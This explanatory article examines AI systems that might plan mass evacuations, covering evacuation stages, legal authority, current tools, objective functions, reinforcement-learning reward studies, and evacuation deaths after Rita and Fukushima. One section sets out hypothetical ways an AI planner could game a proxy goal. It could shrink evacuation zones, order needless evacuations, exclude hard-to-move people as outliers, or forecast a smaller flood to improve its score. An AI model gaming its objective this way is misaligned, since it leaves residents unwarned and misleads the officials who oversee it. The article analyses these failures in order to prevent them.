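# What AI systems that direct mass evacuations should optimize, and whether the public will follow them

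## How does a mass evacuation work, and which parts of it could an AI system direct?

In a mass evacuation, a large population leaves a place threatened by a hazard and, in most cases, later returns. Hurricanes, wildfires, floods and nuclear accidents are the usual causes. Before Hurricane Irma in September 2017, about 6.8 million people left their homes in Florida alone, according to state figures published by the Florida Association of Counties. Officials have long used forecasts, maps and experience to decide which areas leave, when and by which roads. Software now does part of that work. An AI planner, meaning a system that recommends or issues these decisions, would do more of it.

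### From forecast to return

Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Florida Panhandle in October 2026, went through every stage of the process in under a week.

The evacuation began with a forecast from the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters combine the output of several computer models and issue an update every six hours while a hurricane is active. Early on, conventional models predicted that Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI model pointed to the western Panhandle, as Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. If Louisiana had cleared its coast based on those early conventional forecasts, that would have been a false alarm, an evacuation order for a place the hazard does not strike. If the Panhandle counties had waited, they would have risked a missed evacuation, in which the hazard strikes a place that officials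 did not order evacuated in time.

Officials then choose which zones to evacuate. A zone is an area that the authorities have mapped in advance so that they can order it out as a unit. Florida counties letter their zones from A, the most exposed to storm surge (seawater that the wind drives ashore). Hillsborough County added some neighborhoods to Zone E because rescue teams could not reach them quickly if the main roads became impassable, according to its *The time is now for residents to review their evacuation zones* (2026). A planner that drew zones from surge maps alone would leave those neighborhoods out.

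Officials next issue an evacuation order, which is an instruction to leave now. On Thursday, October 8, Escambia County, at the western end of the Panhandle, ordered everyone in Zones A and B to leave, along with everyone in a mobile home or low-lying area in any zone (Reynolds, 2026, *Evacuation Order Issued For Escambia Zones A&B, All Mobile Homes, Low-Lying Areas*). An evacuation warning, a common step in wildfire country, is an official notice to be ready to leave. Some places issue a voluntary order instead.

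An evacuation order comes early enough if lead time is at least as long as clearance time. Lead time is the time between the order and the arrival of the hazard. Clearance time is the time from the order until the last evacuating vehicle leaves the danger area. Suppose a zone holds 24,000 vehicles, its roads carry 2,000 vehicles an hour, and households need three hours to hear the order and pack before the roads fill. Clearance time is then 3 + 24,000/2,000 = 15 hours. With 18 hours of lead time, everyone is out with three hours to spare. If a crash cuts road capacity to 1,500 vehicles an hour, clearance time rises to 3 + 16 = 19 hours, and the last 1,500 vehicles are still on the road when the hazard arrives.

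In a hurricane, the time to evacuate runs out well before landfall. Escambia County officials told residents in 2026 that police, ambulances and fire crews might not reach them once sustained winds hit 39 mph or surge covered the roads. Bridges close at the same wind speed. When the county ordered an evacuation starting at 6 a.m. on October 7, 2017, it expected that the bridges might close by late afternoon, which left residents little more than half a day at best to leave (Escambia County, 2017).

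The order has to reach people. Pinellas County, Florida, sent 171 notifications through its alert system over the three storms of 2024, according to its after-action summary (Pinellas County, 2025). Households then decide whether to leave. The share of people under an order who leave is the compliance rate, and it can vary a good deal from storm to storm in the same place. First responders in Pinellas found compliance low for Hurricane Helene in September 2024, and saw fewer people still in the zones for Hurricane Milton two weeks later. These are the responders' impressions, and the county gave no measured rate. At listening sessions afterwards, some residents said they had hesitated to go, and others had not understood that help with transportation was available.

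Evacuees create traffic as they leave. Florida's main tool for adding road space at short notice is to let them drive on highway shoulders. The state transportation department's *Emergency Shoulder Use* lists hurricanes Irma, Ian in 2022 and Milton as the occasions when it has done this. During Milton, live speed data helped the department decide when to open the shoulders, according to *RITIS in Action* by the University of Maryland's CATT Lab, which runs the data platform.

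Most evacuees stay with relatives or friends or in hotels. Escambia County advised its residents to travel "tens of miles, not hundreds." Other evacuees go to public shelters. Pinellas County, which has nearly a million residents, housed 11,942 people and 1,386 pets in twelve shelters during Hurricane Milton. Escambia opened two shelters for Hurricane Isaias and ran free buses to both. One was for people with special medical needs, who had to register in advance.

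Isaias came ashore near Destin on the night of October 9 as a Category 2 hurricane. By the next morning, Florida had no confirmed storm deaths (Sutton, *DeSantis*, 2026) and Alabama had two (*Ivey Rescinds Evacuation Order as Isaias Kills Two Alabamians*, 2026). These counts don't measure what the evacuation orders achieved, because nobody knows how many of the people who left would have been harmed if they had stayed.

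An evacuation planner also has to manage residents' return. Santa Rosa County, next to Escambia, lifted its evacuation orders on October 12 while a quarter of its traffic signals were still out. The sheriff's chief deputy asked residents to stay home where they could, because sightseers on the roads were slowing crews restoring power and clearing trees (Bestor, 2026, *County begins next phase of hurricane recovery*).

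### Who can give the order, and what "mandatory" means

In the United States, the power to order evacuations comes from state law, and states divide it differently. Florida's counties draw the evacuation zones and take the lead in issuing orders, through either the elected county commissioners or the emergency management director. During Irma, 54 of the 67 counties issued orders; 42 made evacuation mandatory in at least one area, and 12 issued only voluntary orders. Counties can also act on the governor's authority. When Lee County ordered an evacuation for Milton, the responsible official acted "with the powers conferred by the Governor" under the state's emergency statute (Lee County, 2024). Outsiders can easily confuse county and state orders. ABC News' *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (2026) credited Governor Ron DeSantis with ordering evacuations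 in seven counties, including Escambia, although Escambia County had issued its own order.

In Alabama, Governor Kay Ivey ordered the evacuation for the same storm herself, at the request of local officials. The state order applied only to non-residents, tourists and visitors on part of the coast, according to *Ivey Orders Mandatory Coastal Evacuation as Hurricane Isaias Nears Alabama* (2026).

Japan gives the decision to a lower level of government than either state does. Under its Disaster Countermeasures Basic Act, the mayor of a city, town or village issues the evacuation instruction. Until 2021 mayors could also issue a milder "advisory", but parliament abolished it because residents confused the two. Ignoring the instruction is not an offense. Nuclear accidents fall under a separate law, and in March 2011 the national government directed the evacuation around the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

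A "mandatory" evacuation order is weaker than it sounds. Escambia County announced in 2017 that it used neither "voluntary" nor "mandatory" and expected everyone to comply with any evacuation order because it was a government order. But before Hurricane Sally, Escambia County (2020) issued a "voluntary" evacuation. The county's notices in both cases, and for Hurricane Isaias, warned mainly that help might not come, and did not dwell on punishment. WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026) reported that some Navarre Beach homeowners evacuated before Isaias and others stayed despite the orders. Many people would not follow an AI planner's orders even if it had a county's full legal authority.

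### What software does at each step in 2026

AI has gone furthest in forecasting. The National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. Three days before Isaias made landfall, the model predicted the time to within a few hours, while physics-based systems predicted it a day or more too late, according to Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. A planner who trusted the later predictions would have counted on a day of lead time that did not exist. People still turn the models' output into the official forecast. The center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that forecasters provide continuity, since a single model can change sharply from one update to the next.

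Four fire departments in Central Texas are adopting FiSci, an Australian platform that simulates how a wildfire would spread under given wind, vegetation and terrain. One of the chiefs called it "a sundial, not a watch" in Firehouse's *Central Texas Fire Departments Adopt Wildfire Technology*.

The same departments are adopting Genasys for zones and alerts. An official selects an area, and the software uses public map data to estimate the number of people, vehicles and homes there, with daytime and nighttime populations. The departments use those figures to choose shelters, arrival points, routes and large parking lots where people can wait. All of this takes less than five minutes, and the official can begin notifying residents from the same platform. The quality of the underlying map matters a great deal, and AI can help with mapping too. California's state fire agency uses it to track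 buildings and evacuation routes across 31 million acres, according to FireRescue1's *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (2026).

Traffic simulators estimate clearance time. Ladris, from a California startup, simulates an evacuation on a virtual copy of an area's roads, using assumptions about how many people and vehicles are there, to show where queues form. The emergency management office for the Pikes Peak region of Colorado bought it in 2025 on an 18-month contract worth more than $100,000 (Eller, *Officials eye AI to plan wildfire evacuations*). The office's director wanted to test assumptions about routes and to model refuges, such as parking lots, for people who cannot get out in time. Old Dominion University already ran a free tool, FLEET, that estimates how long an area takes to clear, but the director found such software hard to adapt. Nobody in the region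 had yet used Ladris in a live emergency. The fire chief of Palmer Lake, who had tried it on a Fourth of July crowd, said that in a real fire his department would rely on experience and training.

Evacuation simulators have to assume whether and when people will leave. To improve on the usual assumptions, researchers at Florida, Johns Hopkins and Utah, with a federal grant of nearly $1.2 million, are training large language models on survey data to predict individual evacuation decisions. According to the University of Florida's *Multi-university AI research may revolutionize wildfire evacuation*, managers would use the models before any fire to test different ways to draw the zones, where to issue orders first and how to word the messages. Of all the tools under development, this comes closest to providing what an AI planner would need to know about people, but it is a planning aid, and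 the team had reported only preliminary results.

Other research is at a different scale or an earlier stage. *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, concerns safe routes out of a single-story building. The wildfire platform in Caltech's *mITRAR* (2026) is still in development. The design closest to an evacuation planner comes from a University of Washington team, but it is for fire crews. It predicts how several fires will grow under different levels of suppression, then uses a mathematical model to recommend where to send people, according to Falconer's *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (2026). The same structure would be that of an evacuation planner if it assigned departure times to zones instead of crews to fires.

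A general-purpose chatbot can turn a zone, a hazard, a deadline and a route into a short alert in seconds, and translate it, though it can get details wrong. After 2024, Pinellas staff wanted pre-scripted text for critical notices, such as instructions to boil water, and clearer coordination of messages across jurisdictions. A chatbot would be more useful than pre-scripted text for notices that officials can't foresee.

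### Advising, drafting and issuing

These tools differ more in how close they come to issuing the evacuation order than in how sophisticated they are. A system advises when it gives an official a number or an option, such as a clearance time or a likely landfall, and the official writes the order. It drafts when it writes the order, including the zones, routes and text, for an official to approve or change. It issues when it sends the order without anyone's approval. DeepMind's model, FiSci and Ladris advise. Genasys advises on who is at risk and also delivers the official's message. A chatbot that writes the alert is drafting.

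None of these systems issues an evacuation order without human approval. Jason Fallon, an intelligence chief at the US Wildland Fire Service, told Falconer that fire officials remain in control of strategy and action. Genasys takes the same position on its own product. Heller writes in *Is it Really Possible for AI Simulation and Modeling Technology to Inform Emergency Management?* that simulation supports decisions and does not replace them. Fallon and Genasys both have reasons to stress human control, and all the tools above serve American agencies, so a system that orders evacuations without human approval may well exist elsewhere.

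Some public warnings are already automated because seconds count. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system on the US West Coast, detects the first waves and sends alerts to phones with no person in the loop. Automating evacuation orders would be a much larger step. ShakeAlert's alerts are only for taking cover in place, which requires no choice among zones or roads and does little harm if the shaking turns out to be weak.

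The law is a further obstacle, at least in Florida. Lee County's order rested on the powers of a "designated official," and the county administrator signed the order that ended the Milton evacuation in Pinellas (Pinellas County, 2024). Because software holds no such office, a county that wanted it to issue orders would probably have to delegate the power in advance, for instance by adopting a rule that a given forecast triggers a given order.

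In a fast fire, an AI system that is only supposed to draft evacuation orders could in effect end up issuing them, even with no change in the law. An official who receives a complete plan within five minutes, with flames a few miles away, may have time to approve it but not to check it. Fallon gave Falconer an example of an error that a check could catch. A model might not know that the residents at the end of a road have no vehicles and need help to leave. A chief who knows the road would notice that, given enough time to review the plan.

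## What should the planner be told to minimize?

An official who has no time to check an evacuation plan depends on the goal that the designers gave the planner. This goal is written as an objective function, a quantity that the planner tries to minimize or maximize. Researchers have not settled on which quantity to use. *What Is an Effective Evacuation Operation?* (2007) reviewed the measures of success in earlier studies, including implicit ones, and proposed a four-tier framework that includes evacuation time, cumulative exposure to the hazard, and risk that changes with time and place. Studies since then still use different measures, and the choice of measure can determine who gets out.

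### Roads as a network

Most of these measures use the same model of traffic, which is described in *A Critical Survey on the Network Optimization Algorithms for Evacuation Planning Problems* (Dhamala, Pyakurel and Dempe, 2018). Places are points, and road segments are links between them. Each link has a travel time and a capacity, which limits how many people can enter it in a given time. The model tracks flows over time because a road that is full at noon may be empty at three.

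Their worked example has one danger area, one safe place and two routes between them. The quicker route takes 20 minutes and admits 300 people every five minutes, while the slower one takes 25 minutes and admits 400. Within 25 minutes, two groups of 300 finish the quicker route and one group of 400 finishes the slower one, so 1,000 people reach safety. Another 700 arrive every five minutes after that, so moving 3,100 people would take 25 + 3 × 5 = 40 minutes.

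To solve such a problem on a real map, a program builds a time-expanded network. It copies every place for every time step and links each departure to the matching arrival. For example, if the road from a town to a shelter takes four steps, a link runs from the town at step 2 to the shelter at step 6. A link from a place to its own copy one step later represents waiting. Ordinary network algorithms can then find the best flow, although the network grows with every extra step. Real traffic also slows as a road fills, but Dhamala and colleagues report that models that include this slowing are far harder to solve, which is why many planners keep travel times fixed and treat capacity as a hard limit.

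### Why drivers who choose for themselves do worse

The network model assigns people to routes, but drivers usually pick their own. Suppose 4,000 vehicles leave a town with two ways out. The back road takes 60 minutes however many vehicles use it. The highway takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 vehicles on it. Drivers take the highway as long as it is quicker, so all 4,000 end up on it, the back road stays empty, and everyone's trip takes 20 + 40 = 60 minutes.

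A coordinated plan would send x vehicles to the highway and choose x to minimize the total travel time, x(20 + x/100) + 60(4,000 − x). The minimum is at x = 2,000. Highway drivers then need 40 minutes and back-road drivers still need 60, so the average falls to 50 and nobody is worse off. Drivers choosing for themselves don't reach this split, because they don't consider that joining the highway delays everyone else on it by a hundredth of a minute. With 4,000 vehicles on the highway, the last one to join delays the others by about 40 minutes in total.

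Navigation apps tend to make this worse. In a mass evacuation, apps that compute the best route for each driver can send thousands of vehicles onto the same few road segments, according to *Congestion-aware Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Wildfire Evacuation Routing* (Raei, Safarzadeh and Wang, 2026). The paper compares this to the Braess paradox, in which adding a road can make everyone's trip longer.

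But any driver the coordinated plan sends to the back road could save 20 minutes by ignoring the instruction, so a planner that assumes everyone obeys will underestimate clearance time. *An Integrated Scenario Ensemble‐Based Framework for Hurricane Evacuation Modeling* (Davidson, Nozick and colleagues, 2020) takes a more cautious approach. Its system recommends evacuation orders, but its traffic model lets drivers choose their own routes. A planner built this way can influence the evacuation mainly by deciding which zones leave and when.

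### The same plans under different goals

Suppose a flood threatens two zones that share one road, which carries 1,000 vehicles an hour. Zone A has 2,000 vehicles and floods after 2 hours. Zone B has 4,000 vehicles and floods after 6 hours. The planner can order both zones out together, or it can stage the evacuation, which means ordering zones to leave one after another so that they do not all need the road at once.

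If both zones leave together, A's vehicles make up a third of the queue and get about a third of the road's capacity, or 333 vehicles an hour. After two hours, 667 of them are out and the water reaches the other 1,333. If A goes first, its vehicles fill the road for exactly two hours, B's fill it for the next four, and everyone escapes the water. This plan has no slack, so a crash in the first two hours would strand somebody. If B goes first, all 2,000 vehicles in A are still there when the water arrives.

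| Measure | Both together | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance time | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Total time to reach safety | 18,000 vehicle-hours | 18,000 vehicle-hours | 18,000 vehicle-hours |
| Total time in the queue | 18,000 vehicle-hours | 10,000 vehicle-hours | 10,000 vehicle-hours |
| Vehicles still exposed when the water arrives | 1,333 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths, if vehicles hold two people and 1 in 100 of those caught dies | about 27 | 0 | 40 |

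The first three rows leave out the flood and the driving time on an open road, and they count every vehicle as if it got through.

**Clearance time** is C = max tᵢ, where tᵢ is the time at which vehicle i reaches safety. *A Constraint Programming Approach for Non-Preemptive Evacuation Scheduling* (2015) adds each zone's last departure time to the travel time on its route and takes the largest sum. *Large-Scale Zone-Based Evacuation Planning* (2020) defines the minimum clearance time as the shortest time limit within which a plan can move everyone, and searches over time limits to find it. Clearance time favors any plan that keeps the busiest road full to the end. In the example, every such plan takes 6,000/1,000 = 6 hours, whoever is on the road. Clearance time works well when the hazard reaches all the zones at about the same time, and officials need it in any case to compare with lead time.

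**Total travel time** is the sum of all vehicles' travel times, T = Σ tᵢ. Dividing it by the number of vehicles gives the average evacuation time, so both measures favor the same plans, which get many people out early even if a few wait much longer. *Linear programming based evacuation models for a controlled freeway* (2020) shows that on a single controlled freeway, minimizing total travel time also minimizes clearance time. On a wider network the two goals can conflict, because the best average might come from emptying a large suburb quickly while a distant village waits.

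In the two-zone example, the total is the same for every plan because the road delivers 1,000 vehicles an hour regardless of where they come from. Counting only the hours after people leave home favors staging, because B's residents wait at home instead of in traffic. But it rates evacuating B first as highly as evacuating A first, even though evacuating B first leaves all of zone A in the flood.

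**The number still exposed when the hazard arrives** is X = Σₖ max(0, nₖ − eₖ), where nₖ is the number of vehicles in zone k and eₖ is the number that have left by the time the hazard reaches it. Many planning models use the reverse form of this goal and maximize the number who reach safety within a time limit. Minimizing X favors clearing zones in the order the hazard will reach them. On a single road, this order gets everyone out in time if any order can.

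*A Constraint Programming Approach for Non-Preemptive Evacuation Scheduling* also considers a stricter form of staging, in which vehicles from two zones may never use the same stretch of road at the same time. This keeps the zones from delaying one another, but only if people wait for their turn. Residents of zone B who left before being ordered to would take road space from zone A.

**Expected deaths** is D = Σₛ pₛ Σₖ rₖₛ xₖₛ, where pₛ is the probability of hazard scenario s, xₖₛ is the number of people still in zone k in that scenario, and rₖₛ is the chance that a person caught there dies. Minimizing D gives priority to zones where being caught is most dangerous, which can change the plan when there isn't time to evacuate everyone.

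Suppose the water reaches B after 5 hours instead of 6. The road can then carry only 5,000 vehicles in time, and the planner can leave the last 1,000 in either zone. The same number of people are exposed either way. But if a person caught in low-lying A has a 1 in 20 chance of dying and a person caught in B has a 1 in 200 chance, then at two people per vehicle, about 100 people would die if the vehicles were left in A and about 10 if they were left in B.

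Of the measures here, expected deaths comes closest to what officials want, but its inputs are the hardest to estimate. The chance that a person caught by the water dies depends on depth, speed, housing, age and time of day. An estimate that is off by a factor of ten could reverse the choice between A and B. A full count would also include deaths that the evacuation itself causes. Some people would add a fairness rule, since minimizing total deaths may always leave the same neighborhoods until last.

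**Weighted sums** combine several of these, for instance J = X + wQ, where Q is total time in the queue. The designer has to choose w, the number of vehicles caught by the flood that counts as much as one hour in traffic. Davidson and colleagues built their hurricane system to minimize both risk and travel time, because the two sometimes conflict, and tried it on Hurricane Isabel, which struck North Carolina in 2003.

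A poorly chosen weight can produce an absurd plan. If w = 1 and the quantities are in the table's units, the A-first plan scores 0 + 10,000 = 10,000, while ordering nobody to leave scores 6,000 + 0 = 6,000. Lower is better, so the planner would leave all 6,000 vehicles in the path of the flood. With w = 0.01, for the same flood and road, the A-first plan scores 100, far below the 6,000 for ordering nobody to leave.

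A designer can avoid choosing weights by ranking the goals. *A Conflict-Based Path-Generation Heuristic for Evacuation Planning* first maximizes the number of evacuees and then, among the plans that tie, picks the one that postpones the evacuation as long as possible. Waiting is useful because the forecast may improve. But ranking still implies a trade-off, and an extreme one, because the planner would order a whole city out ten hours earlier to get one more vehicle to safety.

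### How a strong optimizer exploits a weak goal

Clearance time and the rate of missed evacuations are proxy goals, or measurable stand-ins for what officials really want. People who use a proxy usually know what it is for and don't pursue it to absurd lengths, but a planner that searches thousands of plans for the best score will find any that score well for the wrong reason. The two cases below come from reasoning about the flood example, not from experiments.

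Suppose the designers score the planner on how quickly it clears the zones it orders out. If it orders out A and B, its score is 6 hours. If it orders out only A, its score is 2 hours and every vehicle under an order escapes, but the water reaches 4,000 vehicles in B that received no order. Drawing the zones smaller always improves this score. The planner can improve its score this way only if it chooses the zones itself. In models such as those in *Large-Scale Zone-Based Evacuation Planning*, a person supplies the list of zones and the number of vehicles in each.

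Now suppose the designers score the planner only on avoiding missed evacuations. The safest way to a perfect score is to order everyone out, including a third zone, C, with 6,000 vehicles that the flood will almost certainly miss. If all three zones leave at once, A's share of the road falls from a third to a sixth. Only 333 of A's vehicles get out in two hours, and the water catches 1,667 instead of 1,333. The score is still perfect if an order counts as timely whenever it goes out before the water arrives, because A was ordered out at the start.

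Averages can cause a milder version of the problem. *Simulation-Assisted Optimization for Large-Scale Evacuation Planning with Congestion-Dependent Delays* (2022) sets the goal of minimizing the average evacuation time of everyone except "outlier" evacuees. Excluding outliers makes technical sense because a few slow cases can distort an average. But if the planner decides who counts as an outlier, it can improve its score by leaving out the people hardest to move, such as households without a car.

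Both of the larger loopholes close if the score covers everyone in the area the hazard reaches, whether or not they received an order, and subtracts something for each person who leaves needlessly. Researchers can already do the first part in simulation. *What Improves Evacuations* (2023) used a model of Florida with 4.1 million households and sorted the outcomes by coast or inland and by whether hurricane-force winds arrived. The study compared several measures, on the grounds that a high evacuation rate may not be good if the storm barely touches the area, and that needless departures may not matter if the people who faced the worst conditions got out.

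In its simulation of Hurricane Irma, about 32 percent of households evacuated statewide, but around Tampa Bay, between 5 and 20 percent of households decided to leave and then stayed because of traffic. A planner scored only on the statewide rate would have little reason to fix that local problem.

In a real emergency, the hazard's reach is unknown until afterwards, so a planner has to act on predicted exposure, and its actual results can only be scored later. A planner that also produced the hazard forecast could improve its predicted score by forecasting a smaller flood. Having a separate organization produce the forecast, as the US National Hurricane Center does today, removes that opportunity.

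### What learned planners have been rewarded for

Several recent studies train planners by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring a higher total reward. The reward is the objective function broken into pieces, and the designers have to assign a value to each piece.

Some studies give the planner a simple objective. *GREAT-EER* (2026) plans bus routes for evacuating San Francisco, and its reward is the number of people evacuated within a time limit. Its designers chose reinforcement learning because they had no strong existing method for the program to copy. In *Effective storm surge risk assessment and deep reinforcement learning based evacuation planning* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues trained a program to guide people through typhoon flooding at Daya Bay in China. From 1,000 random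 starting points, its routes differed little from the best available ones. But the program plans for one evacuee at a time, so it could have the same problem as navigation apps if a whole district followed it.

Raei and colleagues did include congestion. They modeled Lytton, a village in British Columbia that lost about 90 percent of its buildings and land to a wildfire within 15 minutes in 2021. Their model has 492 road junctions, two exits and 42 vehicles, one for each residential lot. Each junction learns which road to send a vehicle down next. A vehicle earns 100 points for reaching its exit and 2 for any step that shortens the remaining distance. It loses 200 for entering the fire zone, 80 for taking a road segment that already carries two or more vehicles, 40 for taking a segment with one vehicle, 10 for returning to a junction, and 1 for every segment driven.

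Two simple rules served as baselines for the learned plan. When every vehicle took the shortest path, the busiest segment carried 35 vehicles, and 36 percent of the routes went through the fire zone. When every vehicle took the shortest path around the fire, the busiest segment carried 38. The learned plan also avoided the fire, and its busiest segment carried 10 vehicles, but its routes were on average 7.4 percent longer than the shortest paths around the fire.

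This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study counts every vehicle assigned to a segment over the whole evacuation and doesn't measure clearance time or deaths. A road that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour can carry 42 in about two and a half minutes, so Lytton's 42 vehicles would hardly have jammed it. Much of the gain also seems to come from how the system spreads out traffic rather than from learning. It routes vehicles in batches of ten and, after each batch, marks down the roads already in use. Without this markdown, congestion returned to about the level of the fire-avoiding rule. A simple shortest-path rule could use the same markdown, but the study didn't test that.

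The point values also rank a vehicle that reaches its exit over five crowded segments (100 − 5 × 80 = −300) below one that drives straight into the fire (−200). This does no harm in practice, because a separate rule removes junctions known to be in the fire zone from the available choices. The fire-free result is therefore due more to that ban than to the points. A ban is safer than a large penalty for preventing outcomes that nobody would accept in exchange for shorter queues, provided that the planner has the fire's location and some other road to use.

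Experiments on poorly chosen weights come from a much smaller setting, school buildings during a shooting. In *GPEvac*, Perkins and Chakraborty (2026) trained a program to direct people room by room in two simulated schools while an attacker moved at random. The program loses points for each person near the attacker, with the largest penalty for those in the same room and none beyond a set distance. It gains points for each person who gets out and loses some for every moment that passes.

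They tested two simple rules for comparison. One sends everybody to the nearest exit by the shortest path, which amounts to minimizing evacuation time while ignoring the danger. It emptied the schools in 102 time steps on average, against 132 for the best learned plan, but people spent three times as long in the same room as the attacker.

The weights mattered even more than the choice of rule. The researchers settled on a danger weight a quarter of the exit weight, which gave the learned plan an exposure score of 4.4. Raising the danger weight to five times the exit weight made people less safe, increasing the score more than eightfold to 36.8. The likely reason is that a program that gets little reward for exits keeps people hiding, where the attacker may eventually find them. The researchers had added the exit reward to prevent this. The score was also worse when the two weights were equal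 than when the danger weight was twice the exit weight, so a designer could not have found the right weight by moving steadily in one direction.

*An Optimized Evacuation Plan for an Active-Shooter Situation Constrained by Network Capacity* (2025) found the opposite error in a similar setting. Its planner did worst with the largest reward for reaching an exit, because people ran for the doors too soon. Most of the other values performed similarly, and the best was usually in the middle of the range. Neither study involved roads, zones or evacuation orders, so they support only the general point that a reasonable-looking weight can produce a bad plan, and that designers have to test weights in simulation before relying on them.

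The other simple rule in the *GPEvac* experiment did much better than heading for the nearest exit. It sends people out only if the path stays a minimum distance from the attacker, and otherwise moves them to the neighboring room farthest from the attacker. The best of ten training runs beat the rule, with 18 percent less time in the attacker's room. The typical run did only slightly better on that measure, took longer to empty the buildings, and earned a slightly lower total reward. Perkins and Chakraborty had tuned the rule carefully for each school, which made it a demanding comparison. The rule has one adjustable number, the minimum distance, which an official could read, question and change.

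## Can an evacuation do more harm than the hazard?

The expected-deaths goal counts only deaths from the hazard, but in two well-documented evacuations many people died because they left. In 2005 the evacuation for Hurricane Rita killed more Texans than the storm did. After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in 2011, Japanese officials attributed more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to evacuation and the aftermath of the disaster, none of them caused by radiation. An AI planner told only to minimize deaths from the hazard would have scored both evacuations as successes.

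### Hurricane Rita

On Wednesday, September 21, 2005, three weeks after Katrina flooded New Orleans, Hurricane Rita was a Category 5 storm heading for the coast near Houston. Officials ordered coastal residents to evacuate starting at 6 p.m. According to the National Weather Service record of the storm, the highways were jammed by then with people who had left earlier in the day, many from inland areas that storm surge could not reach.

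Texas did not open the inbound lanes of its two main interstates to outbound traffic until more than a day into the Hurricane Rita evacuation, and crews had to barricade more than 100 ramps to do it, according to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* (2015). Cars ran out of gasoline and blocked the open lanes. Trips averaged 18 to 24 hours, in severe heat. Rita then turned, weakened and came ashore near the Louisiana border, sparing Houston a direct hit. Bruess (2026), in *Hurricanes Routinely Threaten the Texas Coast*, ranks the evacuation among the worst-executed in American history.

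Counts of the deaths from Hurricane Rita differ. In *Reflection on Lessons Learned*, Baker (2017) attributes over 100 of at least 119 deaths to the evacuation of nearly 3.7 million people. The Texas Tribune reports a state tally of 139 deaths, 73 of them before Rita reached Texas. A bus fire killed 23 people and heat killed 10. The National Weather Service lists 3 deaths from the storm and at least 49 from the evacuation of more than 2.5 million people.

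Part of the gap exists because the tallies cover different areas. The Weather Service record covers only the counties around Houston. It leaves out Beaumont and Port Arthur, where the storm did the most damage in Texas, and it would not include the bus fire, which happened near Dallas. The tallies also classify deaths differently. The state counted its 73 by date, so it misses anyone who died on the way home. Baker's count is by cause. The Weather Service also attributes its 49 deaths to the evacuation, but its county entries show that three of them were from carbon monoxide poisoning in a home without power.

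Any count of deaths by cause depends on judgment. At a death rate of 7 per 1,000 a year, about 70 people die every day in a population of 3.7 million, evacuation or not, so somebody had to decide whether a sick man who died in a stalled car would have survived the week at home. The Weather Service list still shows who was most at risk. Of the 47 people whose ages it gives, 24 were 70 or older, and 21 of all 49 people listed died in vehicles.

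This doesn't make the order to evacuate the coast a mistake. On Wednesday evening nobody knew that Rita would turn, and a Category 5 hurricane could have killed far more than 100 people if it had struck Galveston before people left. But the deaths on the road would have happened wherever the storm went, so officials should weigh such deaths when deciding how many people to move.

Officials can also reduce evacuation deaths. Before Hurricane Ike in 2008, more than 1.5 million people left the same region, and their trips averaged six to eight hours. One assessment found 74 deaths in Texas linked to Ike, seven before landfall. That is fewer than 5 pre-landfall deaths per million evacuees, compared with up to 24 for Rita by the Tribune's figures. Texas had improved its plans by then, but the roads were also emptier because tens of thousands of residents refused to leave, many because they remembered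 Rita.

### Fukushima

On March 12, 2011, the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 km of the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant to leave. It told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors or leave voluntarily. The earthquake and tsunami had killed about 1,600 people in Fukushima Prefecture. A further 2,333 deaths are recorded as "disaster-related", none attributable to radiation, according to Yasumura (2025), in *Offsite Consequences of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*. Of the residents who answered a survey about their movements, 99.8 percent had received less than 5 millisieverts, about two years of average natural background radiation, in the first four months.

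The absence of radiation deaths from that total doesn't prove the evacuation was needless, since people who left received smaller doses than they would have at home. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2026) explains that a disaster-related death is a legal category, created for condolence payments, and not a medical one. The family has to apply, and a local committee decides, sometimes without a medical evaluation. The total of 2,333 omits people whose families never applied, and it can include people who had fled the tsunami rather than the reactor.

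In Minamisoma, a city partly inside the evacuation zone, the committee certified 520 such deaths, more than 30 percent of which occurred over six months after the earthquake. *Indirect Disaster‐Related Deaths Among Hemodialysis Patients* (Yoshida, Sawano et al., 2026) describes 13 of these cases. One was a bedridden man of 80 who needed dialysis three times a week, could not continue it after he was moved, and died 23 days after the disaster. His death is easy to trace to the evacuation. Another man, aged 77, moved seven times, became depressed, kept saying he wanted to go home, and died of a heart attack after 670 days. It is unclear how much the evacuation contributed to his death.

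Hospitals provide the clearest cases. Matsumoto and colleagues report that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after evacuation and 17 more within three months. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* (Yasuda, 2023) identifies the interruption of medical care as the main cause.

*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) is a cohort study of 715 people who had lived in five Minamisoma nursing homes at some point in the five years before the earthquake. Of the 328 who were residents when the earthquake struck, 75 died during the follow-up, which ended for most homes in December 2011. The death rate rose from 14.9 to 39.8 per 100 person-years, a ratio of 2.68 (95 percent confidence interval 2.04 to 3.49). At the earlier rate, about 28 of the 328 would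 have died in that time, so there were about 47 excess deaths, or one for every seven residents.

The researchers then calculated hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups at any given moment, and adjusted them for age, sex and care needs. Compared with the years before the earthquake, the ratio was 2.88 (1.74 to 4.76) in the worst-hit home and 0.77 (0.34 to 1.76) in the least affected, where deaths did not rise. A resident's first move carried 1.94 times the risk of later moves (1.07 to 3.49), though this may be partly because the frailest residents died before they could be moved again. The distance residents were moved made no measurable difference to their risk.

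How each home carried out the move did seem to matter. Three homes left without government help for places that were not ready for them. Their residents slept on floor mattresses, and medical supplies stopped for three days. The home with no rise in deaths had its own medical service, suitable vehicles and government support, and moved its residents once. A fourth home had similar support but a ratio of 2.37, and its residents were sicker to begin with.

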